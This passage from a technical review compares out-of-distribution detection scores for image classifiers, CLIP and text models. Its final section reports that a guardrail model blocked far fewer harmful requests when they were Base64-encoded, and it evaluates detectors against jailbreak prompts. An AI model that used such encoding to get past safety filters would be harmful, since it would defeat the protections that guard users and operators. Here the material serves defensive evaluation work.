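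The same network's embeddings were more informative. Shah measured the cosine distance from each image to its five nearest training embeddings and got an AUROC of 81% on flowers. The network had evidently registered that flowers were different, but its logits did not reflect this. Much of the difference may lie in the null space of the last layer. (The paper compares the 81% with a softmax AUROC of 58%, which conflicts with the 41.5% in its table. The two figures add up to about 100%, so one of them probably has the direction of the score reversed.)

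Shah also improved detection by replacing the softmax with five separate yes-or-no outputs, one per class, so that the network could reject all five. Without any OOD training data, AUROC rose to 75% on cars, 84% on textures and 79% on flowers. Fine-tuning with auxiliary outliers raised energy's AUROC further, to 93.8% on cars, 94.2% on textures and 95.2% on flowers.

In this small study of one network, cars were about as hard for the classifier to reject as flowers, even though cars look nothing like leaves. This suggests that a difference obvious to people may not be obvious in the logits.

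### When the test set favours one score

Some of the disagreement between studies is due to faulty OOD datasets. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual OOD test sets for ImageNet, drawn from the scene photograph collections Places and SUN, contain many images indistinguishable from in-distribution ones. In the Textures dataset, the category "bubbly" overlaps with the ImageNet class "bubble". The problem arises when people select whole categories by name without checking each image.

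An OOD test set that contains images of known classes penalizes scores that correctly recognize those classes, and can reward scores that respond to superficial differences. If 20% of the test images belonged to known classes, a perfect detector would be marked wrong for accepting them, and would get an FPR95 of 19% and an AUROC of 90%. A worse detector that rejects scene photographs because of their style could get a better result.

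Shijo and colleagues' averages include SUN, Places and Textures, so their error rates are probably too high for every method. Burapacheep and Li's ImageNet results are more trustworthy in this respect because they are based on OpenOOD's selection, which removes images with overlapping content, and on NINCO. *In or Out?*, a 2023 paper on fixing ImageNet OOD evaluation, introduced NINCO as a manually checked alternative to contaminated near-OOD sets.

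A clean dataset can still favour one kind of score if it is too uniform. Wang and colleagues compared nine detectors on the BiT network and found that the best one beat the average by 10.5 AUROC points on textures, but by only 5.6 on the more varied OpenImage-O. A detector that suits textures can therefore gain a large advantage when results are averaged over three or four datasets.

ImageNet-O is biased in another way, because its images were chosen from unknown classes that ImageNet classifiers label with high confidence. Softmax confidence is bound to do badly on such images, and energy is likely to do badly too, because high confidence often comes with a high largest logit. Wang and colleagues found that distance and residual scores did well on ImageNet-O, while every score based on logits or probabilities did worse. This selection probably explains part of that gap.

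## For contrastively trained image models, which score works best?

No single score works best on every model. For image-only models trained with labels, energy computed from class prototypes gave the best results on one convolutional network, while nearest-neighbour distance did slightly better on a vision transformer. For CLIP, plain energy over the class names usually did worse than the image's largest similarity to any class name. Subtracting a baseline, such as the image's average similarity to all the class names, gave bigger gains.

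### Image-only models trained with labels

Supervised contrastive training pulls together the embeddings of images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. INK's training loss compares each image with class prototypes instead of with other images. Burapacheep and Li compared two methods trained by comparing images with each other (SSD+ and KNN+) and two trained by comparing images with prototypes (CIDER and INK). They used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC.

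| Method | Training compares images with | Score | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD+ | Other images | Mahalanobis | 56.9% / 85.0% | 61.7% / 80.6% | 57.2% / 77.4% | 64.3% / 76.2% |
| KNN+ | Other images | Nearest neighbour | 21.9% / 92.5% | 53.4% / 84.2% | 46.9% / 83.8% | 59.3% / 79.7% |
| CIDER | Prototypes | Nearest neighbour | 24.2% / 92.0% | 57.4% / 82.4% | 48.3% / 82.8% | 63.2% / 78.2% |
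| INK | Prototypes | Energy | 15.3% / 96.8% | 48.2% / 86.4% | 44.5% / 85.3% | 61.8% / 79.3% |

INK leads in three of the four settings. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, KNN+ is slightly ahead of it, and so is the energy score of an ordinary classifier (59.3% and 79.4%). Softmax confidence on an ordinary classifier, the oldest method in the comparison, has the lowest FPR95 in that setting, at 58.8%.

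INK's lead on ImageNet also depends on the test set. On textures, its FPR95 was 7.5%, compared with 19.9% for KNN+. On OpenImage-O, the most varied far-OOD set, KNN+ had the lower FPR95 (27.4% against 28.3%), but INK's AUROC was five points higher.

### The loss and the score separately

INK differs from KNN+ in both its loss and its score, so comparing those two can't show which one matters. SSD+ and KNN+ are a better comparison because they apparently used the same ImageNet network, a published one trained with the supervised contrastive loss. In the table, replacing SSD+'s Mahalanobis distance with KNN+'s nearest-neighbour distance lowered far-OOD FPR95 by 35 points on ImageNet and 10 points on CIFAR-100.

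KNN+ and CIDER use the same score with the same number of neighbours, but on networks trained with different losses. CIDER's prototype loss raised far-OOD FPR95 by 2.4 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on CIFAR-100 relative to KNN+, so the prototype loss alone does not explain INK's results.

The closest available test of energy against nearest-neighbour distance compares INK, which uses energy, with CIDER, which uses nearest-neighbour distance. INK's far-OOD FPR95 was 9.0 points lower on ImageNet and 3.8 points lower on CIFAR-100. But CIDER's loss has an extra term that pushes the prototypes apart, and Burapacheep and Li don't say whether the two methods shared a network. The cleanest experiment would compare energy, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores on one set of INK embeddings.

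Poorly run baselines probably don't explain INK's lead, because the nearest-neighbour and CIDER papers' first authors helped with them. But the choice of neighbour may matter. KNN+ and CIDER measured the distance to the 1,000th nearest training image on ImageNet, where most classes have about 1,300 images. If an image lies near just one class, its 1,000th neighbour is probably on the far side of that class, so the score approximates the distance from the class as a whole, which a prototype measures more directly.

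On a vision transformer (ViT-B-16), the order reversed, and CIDER did better than INK. Far-OOD FPR95 was 36.5% for CIDER and 38.6% for INK. INK was worse by 1.8 to 2.3 points on all four test sets, including near-OOD. Such uniform differences would make sense if both scores were computed on the same network. If they were, these results would be the best evidence here on the effect of the score alone.

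For that transformer, the Mahalanobis distance on a version trained with ordinary cross-entropy worked better than either contrastive method, with a far-OOD FPR95 of 29.6%. Energy on the same network had an FPR95 of 85.3%. INK's prototypes avoided this severe failure but did not beat the simple distance score.

Another of Burapacheep and Li's experiments suggests that results can vary widely between training runs. They removed half the images from 10 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, which is 5% of the training set, and adjusted the score for the unequal class sizes. INK's far-OOD FPR95 was then about 36%, compared with 44.5% with the full training set. Removing training data shouldn't improve detection by eight points. If chance or some other unreported difference explains the improvement, INK's 2.4-point lead over KNN+ on CIFAR-100 means little. The ImageNet result is more reliable, since INK's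 far-OOD FPR95 had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points over three runs.

Energy scores need much less memory and computation than nearest-neighbour search. If each embedding has 2,048 numbers in single precision, 1.2 million ImageNet embeddings take up about 10 gigabytes, while 1,000 prototypes take up 8 megabytes. Keeping only 1% of the stored embeddings makes the nearest-neighbour search about 90 times faster, but it still takes 13 times as long as computing INK's score. For many uses, both take negligible time compared with running the network itself. Prototypes also let a hospital, for example, deploy a detector without copying a vector for every patient's image.

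### Why softmax might help with CLIP

For CLIP, Ming and colleagues recommend maximum concept matching (MCM), the softmax confidence computed from an image's similarities to the class names at T = 1. This is surprising because softmax confidence often performs worse than energy on far-OOD images with ordinary classifiers.

Their explanation is that cross-entropy training drives the correct logit far above the others, so softmax pushes many confidences close to one, for familiar and unfamiliar images alike. CLIP's similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, and with a long list of names the largest similarity may hardly differ between familiar and unfamiliar images. The gap between the best-matching name and the others differs more, because an OOD image tends to be about equally similar to every name, while a familiar image has one name that fits better than the rest.

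They formalize this by assuming that, for OOD images, the similarities excluding the best-matching name's are on average less than a small amount δ below the second-highest similarity, s₂. The assumption doesn't limit how far the highest similarity can exceed s₂.

The theorem compares two detectors, one that applies a threshold λ to MCM and one that applies a threshold r to the largest similarity. With K class names, MCM accepts no more OOD images than the largest similarity does, provided that

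T > λ(K − 1)(r + δ − s₂) / (Kλ − 1)

The proof works by showing that every OOD image that passes MCM would also pass the other test. To pass MCM, an image's best similarity must be well above its average similarity. By assumption, the other similarities sit close below s₂, so the best one must be above s₂ by a certain margin:

largest similarity > s₂ − δ + (K − 1/λ) T / (K − 1)

If the right-hand side is greater than r, the image also passes the test on the largest similarity.

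Ming and colleagues checked the condition with 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar images and iNaturalist as the unfamiliar ones. They estimated r = 0.26, δ = 0.03, s₂ = 0.23 and λ = 0.011, which requires a temperature above 0.65. Their T = 1 satisfies this, but small changes in these values can raise the required temperature above 1. With λ = 0.0106, which also rounds to 0.011, it is 1.05. The second-highest similarity, s₂, also varies from image to image, and for an OOD image with s₂ = 0.19 the required temperature is 1.09.

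The theorem also holds λ fixed as the temperature rises, which makes it less useful than it sounds. Raising T pulls every confidence down towards 1/K. At a high enough temperature a fixed λ rejects all OOD images, but it rejects all familiar ones as well. In practice one resets λ for each temperature so that 95% of familiar images still pass. Let g be the lead over the average similarity that 95% of familiar images exceed. At high temperatures Kλ is approximately 1 + g/T, and the condition reduces to roughly

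g > r + δ − s₂

The temperature no longer appears. This fits with MCM performing about equally well at any temperature from 0.5 to 100, and it shows that the benefit comes from subtracting the average similarity.

### Does the argument also count against energy?

The theorem does not cover energy, but its proof extends to it. Energy is never lower than the largest similarity, so an OOD image whose largest similarity is above the energy threshold also passes the energy test.

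With the estimates above, any OOD image that passes MCM has a largest similarity above 0.29. If the energy threshold is below 0.29, MCM accepts no more OOD images than energy does. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, energy exceeds the largest similarity by at most 0.046 with 100 class names, and by much less when one name clearly fits best, so the energy threshold would probably be only a little above r = 0.26. This favors MCM over energy at that temperature, as long as the estimates and the assumption are about right.

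The extension fails at T = 1 because the energy scores for 100 names are all close to 4.8, far above any similarity. Energy should do poorly at T = 1 anyway, because it ranks images by their average similarity to the names, which MCM subtracts.

None of this applies to a classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings. Cross-entropy training produces large gaps between its logits, so the classifier may behave like any other softmax classifier.

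### When the average similarity is useful

Ming and colleagues tested MCM and the largest similarity on different kinds of class-name lists, using a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The OOD images were plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures. ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are small subsets of ImageNet classes, including vehicles and animals.

| Class names | FPR95, largest similarity | FPR95, MCM |
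|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Oxford Pets | 0.14% | 1.70% |
| Food-101 | 2.37% | 1.86% |
| ImageNet-10 | 2.22% | 0.33% |
| ImageNet-20 | 13.93% | 2.60% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 69.08% | 42.74% |

Whether the class names on a list share a subject seems to matter as much as how many there are. The pets list names cat and dog breeds, so an image's average similarity to them indicates whether it shows a pet. Subtracting that average discards useful information when the OOD images show forests or fabric. ImageNet-10 includes both aircraft and frogs, so its names have no common subject, and the average similarity depends more on incidental properties of the image. Energy keeps the average, so it should suit a narrow list better than a broad one when the OOD images show a different subject.

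The tests on full ImageNet also compared MCM with other measures of how much one class name stands out. MCM's AUROC was 90.8%, compared with 83.6% for the largest similarity, 73.0% for the variance of the similarities, 70.2% for the gap between the top two and 62.3% for entropy. The top-two gap's low AUROC helps explain why MCM needs a fairly high temperature, since softmax confidence at a low temperature ranks images by that gap.

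At T = 1, entropy for such similar values is approximately log K minus half their variance, so entropy and variance should rank images almost identically. Oddly, their AUROC values differ by 11 points. Either Ming and colleagues used another temperature for entropy, or rounding errors hid the tiny differences in entropy between images. In both cases, entropy's AUROC of 62.3% is a poor guide to how well it can work with CLIP.

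### Energy on a classifier trained on CLIP embeddings

Ming and colleagues' main comparison does include energy, but it uses different logits, which come from a linear layer trained on CLIP's frozen image embeddings with ImageNet's labels. They applied both energy and softmax confidence to that layer's outputs. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, averaged over the same four OOD sets.

| Score | Smaller CLIP (ViT-B/16) | Larger CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
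|---|---|---|
| MCM, class names only | 42.7% / 90.8% | 38.2% / 91.5% |
| Softmax confidence, trained layer | 59.9% / 82.0% | 53.7% / 85.7% |
| Energy, trained layer | 35.9% / 92.3% | 29.4% / 93.5% |

Energy has the best averages for both models. MCM beats softmax confidence and several fully fine-tuned networks but not energy, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that MCM outperforms methods requiring training. However, the trained layer learned from all of ImageNet, while MCM had no labelled images. Better wording narrows the difference without labels. Averaging five prompts, such as "A blurry photo of a" followed by the class name, lowered MCM's FPR95 on the larger model from 38.2% to 35.2%.

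The Mahalanobis distance did badly on the same image embeddings, with an AUROC of 73.1% on ImageNet for the smaller model. In a harder test, with ImageNet-10 as the familiar classes and similar classes from ImageNet-20 as the unfamiliar ones, its FPR95 was 78.3%, compared with 5.0% for MCM. The Mahalanobis distance came first in only one test, where the familiar images showed birds over land or water and the unfamiliar ones showed other objects against the same backgrounds. There its FPR95 was 2.2%, compared with 5.9% for MCM and 39.6% for softmax confidence on a trained layer, which had probably learned to rely on the background.

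The embeddings in these Mahalanobis tests were not scaled to length one. The distance did much better with centred and scaled CLIP embeddings in a small study by Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (*Open Horizons*, 2025). They treated six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown, and trained a linear layer on the frozen embeddings of three networks. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
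|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 60.1% | 65.7% | 84.5% |
| Energy | 64.6% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.1% | 49.1% | 87.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 52.6% | 50.9% | 88.0% |

On the two convolutional networks, the energy score performed best and the distance scores were close to chance. On CLIP, energy and both distance scores were within half a point of each other, which is effectively a tie because the results come from one split of the classes, with no repeated runs reported.

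Practical performance at a strict threshold separated the scores more. When the threshold rejected 95% of the unknown images, energy on CLIP wrongly rejected 37.6% of the known ones, nearest neighbour 38.1% and Mahalanobis 51.8%. (Bhatti and colleagues call this figure FPR@95, but it is the reverse of the usual FPR95, which fixes the acceptance rate for known images.)

Bhatti and colleagues conclude that CLIP's embeddings form compact clusters, which suit distance scores. That may be right, but CLIP also differs from the other two networks in architecture, amount of training data, and perhaps image size. The paper describes the ResNet-50 input as 32 by 32 pixels, while the usual ImageNet version takes 224 by 224. If the convolutional networks received such small images, their near-chance results are weak evidence about their normal embeddings. The study was a class project, and its printed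 energy formula has the wrong sign, although the negative thresholds in the results suggest that the code used the right one.

### Learned prompts

The wording of the prompt affects CLIP's results, so several methods learn part of it. They keep both encoders frozen and leave the class names in the prompt, but replace words such as "a photo of a" with vectors tuned on a few labelled images per class.

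Fine-tuning can change OOD detection more than the choice of score does. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, used the largest similarity as the score in one set of tests. With the classes of Caltech-101, a dataset of varied objects, unmodified CLIP had an FPR95 of 38.0%. Two prompt-learning methods, CoOp and CoCoOp, lowered it to 8.4% and 5.9% with 16 training images per class.

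TipAdaptor reached 13.9% with the same images and no training. It stores the images' embeddings and scores each class by its text similarity plus a weighted average of exp(−β(1 − s)), where s is the input's similarity to a stored image and β sets how quickly this term shrinks as s falls. For unit-length embeddings, the exponential is the same Gaussian function of distance that the energy score sums over stored embeddings. A few labelled images per class can therefore help even when they are used only as reference points.

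Ming and Li recommend MCM for fine-tuned models too, but found that it performed about as well as the largest similarity on narrow sets of classes, such as cars or pets.

### Energy against the largest similarity

Jung, Dipnall and colleagues (2024), in *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score*, compared energy with the largest similarity on the same models, tuned with eight prompt-learning methods. They computed energy at T = 0.01. For near-OOD tests, they trained the prompts on half the classes in each of 11 datasets and treated the other half as unknown. They also tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 in both directions, for a total of 13 tests.

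With PromptSRC, one of the eight methods, and 16 images per class, the largest similarity averaged a near-OOD AUROC of 85.1% and energy averaged 84.6%. Energy was ahead on only two of the 13 datasets. It led by seven points on one of them, a set of aircraft models, but was 1.1 points behind on average across the other 12 datasets.

The result was more lopsided on far-OOD images. With ImageNet classes as the in-distribution classes, energy had a higher (worse) FPR95 than the largest similarity for all eight prompt-learning methods on all four OOD sets. Energy averaged 35.8%, compared with 24.1% for the largest similarity.

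The long list of class names is a likely cause, since it raises the energy score most for images that are about equally similar to every name. The worst case, LoCoOp, fits this explanation. LoCoOp is a prompt-learning method designed for OOD detection, and it trains the prompts so that irrelevant parts of an image are about equally similar to every class name. Its FPR95 on iNaturalist was 51.1% with the largest similarity as the score and 86.0% with energy.

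These results don't condemn energy at temperatures below 0.01, but they do mean that CLIP's own temperature was too high for these lists.

### Subtracting a prompt without a class name

Jung and colleagues also proposed a new baseline to subtract. Their contrastive logit score uses the image's similarity to the learned prompt with the class name left out, written c below:

contrastive logit score = largest similarity − β c

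An energy variant puts the energy score in place of the largest similarity. No OOD images are needed to choose β. It is the slope of a straight-line fit that predicts the largest similarity from c on the few labelled training images:

β = covariance(largest similarity, c) / variance(c)

The subtraction leaves the part of the largest similarity that c doesn't predict. If β is 1, a familiar image with a largest similarity of 0.27 and c = 0.20 scores 0.07, while an unfamiliar one with 0.28 and c = 0.24 scores 0.04. The largest similarity alone would wrongly rank the unfamiliar image higher. MCM makes a similar correction but always subtracts the full average over all class names, whereas β adapts to the dataset.

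Jung and colleagues motivate the score as a ratio of two likelihoods, with c representing the likelihood under the OOD data. They describe this as conceptual motivation, not an exact model. Even as motivation, it is strained, because they also read a high c as a sign that the image has features typical of the familiar data. A simpler account is that c measures how strongly an image matches prompts of this kind, regardless of what the image shows.

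The first column below shows the PromptSRC results over the 13 near-OOD tests. The second shows the average of the published FPR95 values over eight prompt-learning methods and four far-OOD sets, with 1 to 16 images per class.

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest similarity | 85.1% | 24.1% |
| Energy | 84.6% | 35.8% |
| Contrastive logit score | 87.1% | 14.3% |
| Contrastive logit score, energy variant | 87.1% | 19.3% |

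The subtraction improved both the largest-similarity score and the energy score, and made them equal on near-OOD images. On far-OOD images, the energy score still had a higher (worse) FPR95 in all 32 comparisons. The gains were consistent across models. Averaged over the numbers of training images, the subtraction raised near-OOD AUROC in 100 of 104 tests for the largest-similarity score and in 101 of 104 for the energy score.

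For comparison, Jung and colleagues fully fine-tuned an ordinary vision transformer on the same 13 tasks. The best score for that model was another baseline, the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to the closest class. Its AUROC was 86.1%, compared with 84.0% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 70.3% for nearest neighbour.

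Some of these tests may be easier than the label "near-OOD" suggests. ImageNet's usual class order begins with about 400 animals. If the split follows that order, the known half is mostly animals and the unknown half is mostly objects. The prompts for the far-OOD tests came from the same experiments, so those tests may also have used only half of ImageNet's classes. That would make them easier than the tests of unmodified CLIP, which used all 1,000.

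### Adding names for what the image might be instead

A user can also give CLIP names outside the known classes, so that an unfamiliar image has something better to match. With K known names and L extra ones, the score is the share of the softmax probability that goes to the known names:

P = sum over known names of exp(s_i/T) / sum over all K + L names of exp(s_j/T)

This score is a comparison of two energy scores. If S_known and S_extra are the energies over the two lists at temperature T, then

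log [P / (1 − P)] = (S_known − S_extra) / T

For example, an unfamiliar image might have similarities of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.22 to three known names, and 0.28 and 0.15 to two extra names. At T = 0.01, the energy is 0.244 for the known names and 0.280 for the extra names, so P is 0.03. Raising all the image's similarities equally doesn't change P, so the extra names also act as a baseline.

Choosing names for the OOD classes is difficult. Ming and colleagues describe one earlier method that requires the user to know these names, and another that generates them from a caption of each image but can duplicate a known name. If the known list includes "bird" and the caption of a familiar photograph adds "bird" again, the two copies share the probability and P drops to about 0.5. Even after they added a better caption generator and a filter for duplicates, MCM did better than the caption-based method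 on every OOD set they tried with ImageNet-20.

Later methods choose or learn negative names and prompts in advance. NegLabel adds a fixed set of names unlike the known classes, and AdaNeg adapts the negative references at test time. The AUROC values below come from Jung and colleagues, who took the far-OOD values from an earlier paper. All three methods use CLIP without tuned prompts.

| Method | Far-OOD | Near-OOD, 13 datasets |
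|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| NegLabel | 94.2% | 78.5% |
| AdaNeg | 96.7% | 74.3% |

Negative names clearly helped on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, NegLabel beat MCM on eight datasets and lost on five. Its average lead there was 7.5 points, but this average is less informative because much of it comes from a dataset of aircraft models, where NegLabel had an AUROC of 70.2% and MCM 28.1%. Without that dataset, the lead shrinks to 4.6 points. MCM's AUROC on aircraft is far below chance, so the best-matching name usually stood out more for unknown aircraft than for known ones. On CIFAR-100, NegLabel was seven points worse than MCM.

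A negative name that is far from all the known classes may not describe a near-OOD image. An unknown texture, for instance, may match the known textures better than it matches any negative name. AdaNeg had the best far-OOD result of the three but fell to 52.9% on Caltech-101, close to chance.

Learning the negative prompts from labelled images did not solve this. NegPrompt, which learns them from 16 images per class, had a near-OOD AUROC of 81.6%, compared with 85.1% when the score was the largest similarity to PromptSRC's prompts. The two methods learn different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negative ones.

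## Does the energy score work for text and for detecting unfamiliar attacks?

The energy score can detect unfamiliar text when the classifier has many classes. In one test with 150 classes, it did better than a distance score. With two classes, it improves little on softmax confidence. Distance scores clearly beat it in most text comparisons. Both kinds of score can also misjudge whether a prompt is harmful, because an attack can look ordinary and a harmless prompt can look strange.

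### What counts as unfamiliar text

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) distinguishes two ways a text can be OOD. In a semantic shift, the text belongs to a class the model wasn't trained on, such as a sports article given to a classifier trained only on politics and business. In a background shift, the classes stay the same but the style or subject changes, as when a classifier trained on long film reviews receives single sentences from reviews. The full-spectrum image tests count background shift as in-distribution. Many test sets combine both shifts.

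For a customer-service assistant, an OOD input is usually a new intent, a request outside the list of things the assistant can do. For a safety filter, it may be a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to make a language model do something it was trained to refuse.

### New intents among 150 known ones

*Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (Wu, Zeng et al., 2022) tested the energy score on CLINC, a collection of short user requests with 150 known intents in ten domains. The classifier was a BiLSTM, a type of network older than today's language models. The test set contained 4,500 requests with known intents and 1,000 without.

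They measured detection by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected requests that were OOD) and recall (the share of OOD requests that the detector rejected). A detector that rejected every request would get an F1 of 31%.

| Score | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 41.4% | 44.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.1% | 65.8% |
| Energy | 68.1% | 69.6% |

The recall and F1 values imply a precision of about 49% for softmax confidence and 71% for energy. Energy improved both precision and recall, so the gain over softmax confidence isn't just the result of a stricter threshold. The best scoring temperatures were between 0.5 and 1, close to the usual T = 1.

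Training with a small set of labelled OOD requests raised energy's F1 to 74.1%. This training added the simple difference loss that Liu and colleagues had abandoned for images. On CLINC, the energy scores of known and unknown requests both fell, but each group's scores also became less spread out, so the two groups overlapped less.

### Why two classes leave energy little to add

Many text classifiers have only two classes, such as positive and negative. For two logits with mean m and difference d, the energy score at T = 1 is

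energy score = m + log [ exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) ]

In a two-class model, softmax confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−|d|)), where d is the difference between the two logits. Softmax confidence and negative energy both rise with |d|, so if the mean logit m is the same for every text, they rank all texts identically. The entropy score and the maximum logit then give the same ranking too. Energy can therefore improve on softmax confidence only through differences in the mean logit, which ordinary training hardly controls.

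In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Chen, Bi and colleagues compared OOD scores on RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model that they fine-tuned separately on four datasets. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews in two classes, TREC-10 contains questions labelled by type, and 20 Newsgroups contains messages labelled with one of 20 topics. The table shows the FPR95 of each score, averaged over several OOD datasets from other tasks.

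| Score | SST-2 | IMDB | TREC-10 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 70.0% | 22.4% | 24.2% | 50.0% |
| Energy | 72.4% | 24.0% | 19.7% | 32.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.8% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Energy was slightly worse than softmax confidence on the two-class datasets and much better on 20 Newsgroups, as we would expect from the formula. The Mahalanobis distance beat both on every dataset.

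The last row uses the same distance on a different embedding. The usual embedding is the last layer's vector for a special token at the start of the text, and fine-tuning shapes that vector for the classification task. Chen and colleagues instead averaged the vectors of all tokens in all layers, which keeps more information about length, grammar and style. With SST-2 as the familiar data and IMDB's longer reviews as the unfamiliar data, this raised AUROC from 70% to 98%. On new classes of news article, AUROC barely changed, from 83.4% to 83.8%.

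Three classes don't seem to be enough either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested BART, another pre-trained language model, after training it on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the 95% threshold, softmax confidence, the maximum logit, entropy and energy all accepted a large majority of the OOD texts.

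### New domains and new classes reverse the ranking

Distance scores can also use a language model that has not been fine-tuned. Uppaal and colleagues compared such a model with fine-tuned copies. The table shows three of their nine dataset pairs, with FPR95 first and AUROC second. The fine-tuned RoBERTa models were trained for ten epochs with ordinary cross-entropy loss.

| Model and score | New domain | New style | New classes |
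|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, softmax confidence | 68.4% / 83.3% | 81.3% / 78.1% | 67.6% / 84.4% |
| Fine-tuned, energy | 46.9% / 85.3% | 81.3% / 79.4% | 54.1% / 86.6% |
| Fine-tuned, nearest neighbour | 41.0% / 92.2% | 74.1% / 86.5% | 48.9% / 92.4% |
| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 28.5% / 94.5% | 61.8% / 89.3% | 47.9% / 88.7% |
| Pre-trained, nearest neighbour | 0.0% / 100.0% | 21.0% / 96.7% | 84.5% / 81.6% |
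| Pre-trained, Mahalanobis | 0.0% / 100.0% | 0.4% / 99.6% | 93.9% / 55.0% |

For the new domain, the familiar texts came from 20 Newsgroups and the unfamiliar ones from RTE, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference. For the new style, they came from IMDB and SST-2, respectively. For the new classes, both came from one collection of news articles, where topics such as politics and crime were familiar and topics such as food and travel were unfamiliar.

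Without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect on the new domain and the new style but close to chance on new classes, where energy on the fine-tuned model did far better. However, both distances beat energy in all three cases when computed on the fine-tuned model, so the reversed ranking on new classes is due more to the embedding than to the score.

The angles between embeddings explain the reversal. In the pre-trained model, the average embeddings of the 20 newsgroup topics were only about 1.5 degrees apart, and individual messages were about 4 degrees from their topic's average. The messages form one tight cluster, which makes texts from another domain easy to detect but makes the topics hard to tell apart. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the topic averages were about 91 degrees apart, and individual messages were about 20 degrees from their own topic's average. Texts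 from other domains can then fall between the topics, where a distance score is worse at distinguishing them from familiar texts.

More fine-tuning improved the detection of new classes. Energy's AUROC on the news articles rose from 81.0% after one epoch to 86.6% after ten, while the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC on the new domain fell from 96.1% to 94.5%. A system that has to detect both kinds of shift could keep a pre-trained copy of the model alongside the fine-tuned one, but it would then have to run two networks.

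Energy's lead over the Mahalanobis distance on CLINC remains an exception. It may be due to CLINC's 150 intents, since the logits of 150 classes can depend on many more directions of the embedding than the logits of two. The older BiLSTM may also have produced embeddings that don't work well with distances. Chen and colleagues got an AUROC of 97.6% on CLINC using the Mahalanobis distance with RoBERTa, but they didn't report energy for that test.

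### Contrastively trained sentence encoders

A sentence encoder turns a text into one embedding, usually so that a search system can find texts with similar meanings. The prototype and stored-embedding forms of energy would apply directly to these models, but published tests seem to be scarce. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) includes energy as a baseline for its harmful-prompt detector, T3, which uses nearest-neighbour statistics instead. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) uses an energy-based method to decide when a medical system that looks up documents should decline to answer.

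*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses "energy score" for its own composite score, computed from activations inside a language model. It reports that this score detects unfamiliar inputs better than entropy and at least as well as the Mahalanobis distance, but because the score is not free energy, the result is not evidence about free energy.

There is more evidence on distances. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of SimCSE, a contrastively trained sentence encoder, without fine-tuning them on the familiar data. The version trained without labels averaged an FPR95 of 28.6%, and the version trained with labels averaged 17.8%, close to the 17.4% of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. Results for the label-free version ranged from 0% with 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data to 62.7% with TREC-10. After fine-tuning and averaging over all layers, every model had an FPR95 between 2.2% and 3.3%,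 so earlier contrastive training made little difference.

Uppaal and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa with a supervised contrastive loss alongside cross-entropy and varied the training temperature. With 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data and RTE as the unfamiliar data, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 lowered the energy score's AUROC from 86.8% to 81.4%, while the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC fell only from 93.0% to 91.2%. The energy still came from the classifier's logits, so this tests contrastive training, not an energy computed from similarities. For IMDB, which has two classes, a temperature of 0.7 worked best.

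### A guardrail that looks for new jailbreaks

A guardrail is a separate model that checks prompts before they reach a language model. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) first tested LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, on harmful requests. It blocked 72% of the requests in plain language but only 12% of the same requests encoded in Base64, which replaces readable text with a string of letters and digits.

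Their own guardrail is a small GPT-2 model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe and separately flags unfamiliar ones. They trained it with cross-entropy plus the two-margin energy loss of Liu and colleagues. The familiar data were 19,138 short prompts in ordinary language, both safe and unsafe, and the auxiliary outliers were 17,176 jailbreak prompts.

Yang and colleagues compared four scores for detecting jailbreaks: energy, the Mahalanobis distance, a likelihood ratio and the disagreement among several predictions. They tested them on 954 ordinary prompts and 1,050 jailbreaks, 105 for each of ten attack methods. They set each threshold at the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of the scores on the training prompts. The Mahalanobis distance had the best F1, 96.1%, with a precision of 96.8% and a recall of 95.5%. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 69%. Energy had a lower F1 than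 the Mahalanobis distance at all three thresholds, and its precision and recall were further apart.

Those figures imply about 33 false alarms among the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, although the 99th-percentile threshold should have produced about 1%. Prompts from the training set probably lie closer to the class averages than new ones do, so a separate set of familiar prompts would give a more accurate threshold. (The paper also gives the number of detected jailbreaks as 992, which would be a recall of 94.5%.)

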